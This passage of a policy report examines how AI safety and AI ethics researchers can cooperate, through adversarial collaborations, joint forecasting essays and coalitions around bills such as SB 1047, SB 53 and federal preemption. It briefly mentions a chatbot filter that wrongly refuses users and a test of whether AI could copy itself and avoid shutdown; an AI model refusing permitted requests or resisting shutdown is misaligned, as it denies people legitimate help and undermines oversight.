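Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the filler, and his prediction held. Kahneman proposed adding more fillers, and the error returned. None of the three had expected the fillers to matter so much. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that the error disappears under some conditions. They still disagreed about why, and each wrote his own discussion of the results.

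Their recommended procedure, which Kahneman had first drafted, has eight steps:

1. Before publishing a criticism, consider proposing a joint study. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter.
2. Design a first study that puts both claims at risk. Each side says which results would change its mind and how it would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter writes this down.
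3. If anyone disputes unpublished data, repeat that experiment as well.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose another.
5. Agree to publish one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the shared parts, and the opponents write separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
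7. Set deadlines and work quickly, because delay breeds discord.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that major revisions may be impossible.

The method was older than its authors thought. An *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar collaboration. The Linda experiments were also specific enough for other researchers to repeat. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues did so in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*. Their conclusion, given in the title, is closer to Kahneman's view than to Hertwig's.

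Two of the six could follow these steps to find out whether people try again after the chatbot wrongly refuses to answer them. Suppose the safety researcher predicts that at least 70% will rephrase the question and get an answer, while the ethics researcher predicts that fewer than 40% will. They agree beforehand to treat any result in between as inconclusive. If the result is 30%, the safety researcher can no longer say that the filter is a minor inconvenience. She can still support it, because the study doesn't show whether the filter's benefits outweigh the harm of wrongly refusing people.

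### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

People who disagree about the next century can't run another experiment within months, as Kahneman and Hertwig could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, describes an attempt to use the method anyway. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and generalist forecasters had given very different estimates of the danger from AI. The institute followed up in April and May 2023 by having 22 people who disagreed spend many hours on the question together.

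The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the answer to even one of the best questions would probably narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

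Such questions are hard to find. For example, suppose a worried expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and they consider whether AI will pass a certain test by 2030.

| | Present estimate | Chance of a pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20% | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | 19 points | | 16.5 points | 17.5 points |

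Neither person expects their estimate to rise or fall on average. The sceptic's two possible later estimates, for instance, average 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. Yet the gap shrinks whatever happens, because they disagree about how likely a pass is. If they had given a pass the same probability, the average gap afterwards would still have been 19 points. So opponents who expect the same things over the next few years can't count on their views converging in that time.

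The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When asked how likely AI was to cause very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this agreement one of the study's thought-provoking conclusions. The broader list of outcomes explains some of the convergence, so the groups differed over more than timing.

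The study is useful because it shows where the disagreement lies, even though nobody switched sides. The institute's original report had the subtitle "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". The version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), has the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

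It is only partial evidence about AI safety and AI ethics. Not all sceptics of existential risk are AI ethics researchers, and a forecaster who thinks extinction unlikely may have no interest in biased hiring software. The participants also argued about the probability of a catastrophe, not about whether preventing it should come before helping people AI harms now.

### The joint essay on two forecasts

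Two widely read texts appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described how AI might transform the world within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk.

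The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who attended, wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others. They rewrote it several times until it represented their views.

The table lists the main agreements and the questions that remained open. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

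| Subject | What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about AI's ability to do real jobs |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, but its arrival within a decade would not be "normal" | When it will arrive: the "AI 2027" authors' median dates run from 2030 to 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it soon |
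| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would be enough for very capable systems |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause rapid progress at all |
| Oversight | Governments and companies should support independent audits, whistleblowers and safe harbours for researchers | How to choose auditors and what they may publish |

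The last row shows that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who consider it remote can both support a safe harbour, which is good news for the six.

The joint essay leaves out a dispute that matters a great deal to relations between safety and ethics, which is whether a category of "speculative risk" exists and deserves low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that it does, a position close to the distraction argument. This is one of six of their claims that the "AI 2027" side rejects in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find, and the joint essay wasn't an attempt to build one.

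The authors promised to keep working together on metrics that would show early which forecast is coming true. That will be difficult because, as in the invented example, the more their predictions for the next few years overlap, the fewer events can provide evidence for one forecast over the other.

This case is closer to cooperation between the two communities than the forecasting study. Narayanan has a record in fairness research, and Kapoor co-wrote the safe harbour proposal. But like that study, it is partial evidence, because the essay discusses how fast AI will advance and what to do about it, not discrimination or the treatment of workers.

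### How agreed wording can hide a dispute

Forecasts can be as vague as the policy statements that Stix and Maas warned about. Kapoor and colleagues write that it is "possible" for AI to saturate existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, a claim that someone could accept whether they thought the probability was 10% or 90%. Both groups in the forecasting study could have signed a statement that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, which would have concealed that one group thought this more than 160 times as likely as the other did.

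A heading can also make a broader claim than the text below it. One heading in the joint essay is "AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems". The paragraph below it applies this only to current AI, and a footnote adds that the "AI 2027" authors might favour handing over important decisions later, once researchers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. The footnote discloses this openly, but a politician who quotes the heading will probably leave the footnote out.

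Sometimes a definition leaves the disputed question open. Bengio's first edition defines misalignment as a tendency to act against "human intentions or values", and adds that these may be the values of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Suppose an employer orders a hiring tool that prefers young applicants, and the tool does so. It is aligned with the employer but misaligned with the rejected applicants. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could both write that companies should reduce misalignment while disagreeing about whether this tool is misaligned.

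The six authors can test a sentence before signing it by each writing a number or an example next to it. If they all agree that wrongful refusals should be "rare", but one means 2% and another means 20%, they haven't agreed yet. They can then argue until they settle on a number, or print both numbers.

A synthesis is the better format when readers need an overview of many questions, or when no experiment could settle the dispute soon. It takes many people and a firm decision about scope, and it needs to give the number or names of those who dissent for the dissent to be informative. An adversarial collaboration suits a few opponents who disagree about a factual question they can answer within months, and it works only if each can name a result that would change their mind. A list of shared conclusions takes the least work and is useful when the authors want to support a particular measure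 for different reasons, as in an incompletely theorised agreement.

The chatbot report needs parts of all three. The six can describe the existing research on multilingual safeguards together and publish the error rates as a joint result. They can run the study of refused users as an adversarial collaboration and list the legal protections all six support. On whether to keep the filter, they should write two short signed statements, each giving the number of wrongful refusals its signers would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

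## Campaigning together on legislation

The six researchers have a report on the chatbot and a draft rule protecting outside testers, and they need legislators to vote for the rule. Organisations that want the same law can pursue it in three ways. They can campaign separately for the same clause. They can form a single-issue coalition, whose members sign one request and remain free to disagree about everything else. Or they can write a shared platform of principles meant to guide their positions on many laws.

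### Separate campaigns for the same clause in Europe

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The draft regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, this effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* describes how the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added wording in 2022 for cases where a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system.

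*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (April 2023), a brief by ethics researchers, called for the law to go further and cover general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle, including the work of its original developers. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the brief with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR and colleagues from Mozilla, Hugging Face and Yale. Another 57 people and institutions signed it.

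The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru had criticised on 31 March, wanted much the same thing. In its July position paper (2023), the institute backed the European Parliament's version of the Act, which put most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems because they have the money and knowledge to comply. It also wanted the law to cover systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over long periods.

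Both groups faced the same opponents. In an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, European companies complained that Parliament's version would regulate these models heavily regardless of how they were used, and warned that innovative firms might leave.

The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. It adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Each side therefore got part of what it wanted, but this was not a cross-community project, because the two sides didn't meet or agree on any text together. Neither had to accept the other's view, whether the institute's worries about systems that plan or AI Now's account of present harms.

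It is also hard to say who influenced the text. Parliament's version already existed when the institute published its July paper, so the paper can't have shaped it, though earlier lobbying might have. AI Now's brief came out before Parliament adopted its position, so it could have influenced the text, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

### A coalition against a federal ban on state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause passed its committee on 14 May. Five days later, 141 organisations sent Congress a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

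DAIR and the research institute Data & Society signed. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Encode AI, a youth organisation that had co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risk the year before. Neither AI Now nor the Future of Life Institute is on the list, but this doesn't show that either refused. Perhaps they preferred to campaign separately, or nobody asked them.

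The signers named discrimination, unfair rents, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons among the dangers of leaving AI unregulated. They wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill. Their campaign closely fits Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, since they had to agree only that Congress should delete Section 43201(c).

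Other letters made the same request to different audiences:

- On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), Encode and two other groups led 77 organisations in a letter about the danger to children.
- In June, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had also signed the May letter, led more than 50 civil rights organisations in a letter of their own, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).
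- Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise a letter from state legislators of both parties, which *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes.

Separate letters let each group give its own reasons, so civil rights organisations didn't need to mention biological weapons. On the other side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations argued that more than 1,000 state and local bills would create a patchwork of rules.

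The House kept the clause despite the May letters, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The letters can't fully explain that result. Axios had reported a backlash from Republican as well as Democratic states, and senators would have known that their own states' officials were angry without hearing it from advocacy groups.

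### What happened to the coalition in 2026

In November 2025, the ban's supporters tried again by seeking to add it to a defence bill. More than 250 organisations opposed this in a letter, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The letter reused the May passage about rents, civil rights and biological weapons. Three weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

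Colorado weakened its AI law without a federal statute forcing it to. The state had passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the May 2025 letter, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

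The coalition faced a more serious test on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have set new federal rules and, for three years, overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. Demand Progress organised another letter against it, whose signers included the union SEIU and Public Citizen. A safety group also objected, but it complained that the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

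The draft offered the two communities different trade-offs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have left in place general civil rights and privacy laws, along with state rules on how people use AI. But it would have overridden AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Ethics researchers study such data to find out where bias comes from. The same legislators also proposed national incident reports and outside reviews of the most advanced models, and safety researchers might accept the loss of AB 2013 in exchange for these.

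Those safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill in a statement that didn't mention pre-emption. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), because it acknowledges that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. Neither statement shows that safety advocates would give up state laws, but none of them had praised a ban on those laws that offered nothing in return.

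In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", which keeps state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. At the end of November, the full text had not been published, and Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules.

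*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December where the parties were still arguing about preemption. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected even to a temporary ban.

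### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute took a broader approach in January 2026, when about 90 people met in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. They included trade unionists, conservative commentators, progressive campaigners and religious leaders. The organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

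The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It has 33 principles, although Dawn and other outlets reported 34. The signatories include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio from the safety side and, from the ethics side, Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and became president of the Signal Foundation. Their signatures make it a cross-community project, although signing a text is a smaller commitment than helping to write it. The list later grew to 908 people and 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, was among those added, although the organisers had kept industry leaders out of the drafting.

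Many of the principles would suit both communities. These principles oppose AI monopolies, give people rights over their personal data, and make developers and deployers legally liable for defects. Others come more directly from AI safety, such as an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But no principle mentions discrimination or bias, the subject AI ethics is best known for.

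The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement. It added a demand to protect workers' civil rights and rejected the idea that adopting AI is inevitable. Kerry McInerney had made a similar complaint about the pause letter in 2023.

People who agreed on principles still disagreed on measures. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, according to Texas Public Radio. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who had signed the declaration, spoke at the same event. He wanted to slow development down and cut China off from American AI, which is incompatible with negotiating a treaty with China on AI.

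### Why support for SB 1047 divided

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, in February 2024. A California State Senate analysis lists its co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). None of them is an AI ethics research organisation.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about ten times the computing power behind any model of the time. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or harm of comparable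 severity.

The bill would therefore have applied to no system then in use. It would not have covered biased hiring software, which was too small and did a different kind of harm from the kind the bill addressed. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for systemic risk that is ten times lower, and it also regulates hiring software of any size. Ethics researchers who wanted to help people AI was already harming had much more reason to campaign for the European law.

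Prominent researchers took opposite sides on the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supports it as "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Academics from seven University of California campuses and two other universities also opposed it, according to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that was campaigning against the bill.

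In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) reports that Li and the Californian academics feared the shutdown rule would damage open-source AI. Wiener said the rule was never meant to apply to open models and amended the bill to make this clear. Lovely also notes that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, had backed Li's company, which is a reason to check her argument but not to reject it. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, other researchers who work with open models responded to the same concern and defended the bill.

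These opponents don't represent AI ethics as a whole, and nobody counted how many ethics researchers supported or opposed the bill. But their worry about open models resembles many ethics researchers' worry about companies controlling access to AI. Representative Zoe Lofgren also made the distraction argument, writing that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener and the heads of two sponsoring organisations told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. This was a fair correction, but it offered nothing to people concerned mainly with bias.

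The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a less demanding bill. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, this time with the Secure AI Project. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness, supported the bill, as did labour groups and the AI company Anthropic. The Senate voted for it 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7 (California Legislature, 2025), and Newsom signed it.

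| Campaign | What supporters had to agree on | Safety side | Ethics side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, 2023 | Nothing, because they campaigned separately | Future of Life Institute | AI Now, DAIR | The Act covers these models |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Deleting one clause | Encode AI | DAIR, Data & Society | The Senate removed the clause |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Strict duties to prevent catastrophes | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Bengio, Russell | No research organisation among the sponsors | Passed, then vetoed |
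| SB 53, 2025 | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Encode, Secure AI Project | TechEquity Action, though it is not a research body | Became law |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | 33 general principles | Future of Life Institute, Bengio, Russell | Whittaker | Not a bill |

California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 comfortably. The governor vetoed the first and signed the second, which was weaker, so SB 53's success doesn't show that a broader coalition made the difference.

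### The common-opponent argument

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety community, argues that the two sides should stop fighting each other and oppose the technology industry together. It cites Meta's 30 lobbyists on AI and a finding that two thirds of meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with industry. It also suggests that companies benefit from the quarrel. For example, Meta's Nick Clegg urged people to concentrate on current problems instead of "speculative future risks", but the writer doubts that Meta cares much about either.

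The two communities often want rules that large companies oppose, but having common opponents did not unite them behind SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought the bill, so it should have been the easiest case if a common opponent were enough.

Groups can unite against a bill more easily than for one. To oppose the ban on state AI laws, each group only had to want to keep the existing ones. Supporting SB 1047 required them to favor the same new text and to think it worth the time they could have spent on a bill of their own.

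A bill can divide allies even when they still face the same opponent. Suppose a safety group values national audits of advanced models at five points and would lose one point if California's law on training data disappeared. An ethics group values the audits at two points and would lose four if the law disappeared. A bill that only removes the California law would leave both groups worse off, so both would oppose it. A bill that removes the law but adds the audits would give the safety group a net gain of four points and the ethics group a net loss of two. Companies could therefore split the coalition by accepting audits they expected to face anyway.

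Industry isn't uniformly opposed to AI legislation either. Anthropic asked for extensive changes to SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's audience of broadband executives that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. A safety group might therefore agree more with a developer than with an ethics group on some clauses, which would be awkward for an alliance based on opposing developers.

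A common opponent may help the six recruit, since most people who test AI systems dislike legal threats from companies. They will still have to decide what to put in the bill. They should ask other organisations to support the specific clause that protects testers, and decide beforehand whether they would give up another protection to get that clause.

### Cheap signatures and unequal money

One objection to broad declarations is that they require very little of the people who sign them. The Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 cites the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose 1,200 endorsers included DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The 23 principles included not cutting corners on safety and avoiding an arms race. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. Companies still went on to compete fiercely, and the analysis calls the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

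The Pro-Human AI Declaration has the same weakness in places. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 83% of people polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Signatories give up nothing by endorsing that statement, and a company could endorse it too.

But some of the principles are more demanding, including criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm and a halt to superintelligence that most leading AI companies would reject. Signing can also damage someone's reputation. Some of Whittaker's colleagues won't have liked seeing her name on the same list as Bannon's. A declaration can also introduce people who later work on a bill together, though nobody has shown that this one did. The objection is therefore a strong warning against counting signatures but a weaker reason not to sign.

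Another objection is that the partner with more money sets the agenda. The Future of Life Institute convened the New Orleans meeting and wrote the declaration's preamble, according to the conference text in its *Keep The Future Human* (2026). The institute also launched an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million to promote similar ideas in five states. The missing reference to discrimination is what one would expect if a safety organisation had chosen the subjects.

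The coalition wrote the principles at several workshops and ratified them together, so the institute did not dictate them. Another possible explanation for the omission is that conservative signatories would have refused a principle about discrimination, whoever paid for the meeting. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, an ethics researcher would be signing a platform that leaves out the subject that might matter most to her. She could publish her own statement beside it, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did.

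The campaign against the ban on state laws suggests that it is better to have an outside group convene joint letters. Demand Progress, which belongs to neither community, convened the May letter, and civil rights organisations led another. Safety groups joined a text that already named discrimination, and they got a mention of biological weapons added to the same sentence. An outside convener can still have an agenda, but neither community has to sign a document the other controls.

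### Judging influence by what changed

Signature counts are a poor guide to influence. The May 2025 letter had 141 signatories, but the House kept the ban. The November letter had over 250, but the president issued an executive order against state laws. A better test is to compare what a campaign asked for with later amendments, votes and enacted text, then look for other causes of any change.

Amendments can also reflect the influence of people outside a coalition. SB 53 became law with support from safety groups, unions and an AI company, but a later California State Assembly analysis lists changes that weakened the bill. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept some risk assessments confidential. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI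 to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

One amendment to SB 53 also overrode local rules on frontier models. Encode had signed a letter that spring against federal pre-emption of state and local laws, yet it sponsored a state bill that pre-empted local ones. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the federal clause would have removed protections without replacing them, while SB 53 replaced local rules with a state law. Encode's sponsorship does suggest that some members of the 2025 coalition would accept federal pre-emption on the right terms, and others might not.

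Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act is the most promising sign of influence on federal law. EPIC and the organisations in the letters had argued for keeping state protections, and her outline would keep the stronger ones. But she published it about two weeks after Democrats won Congress, and the election alone might explain the change. Three days after she published the outline, the National Governors Association asked for a framework that preserved state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.
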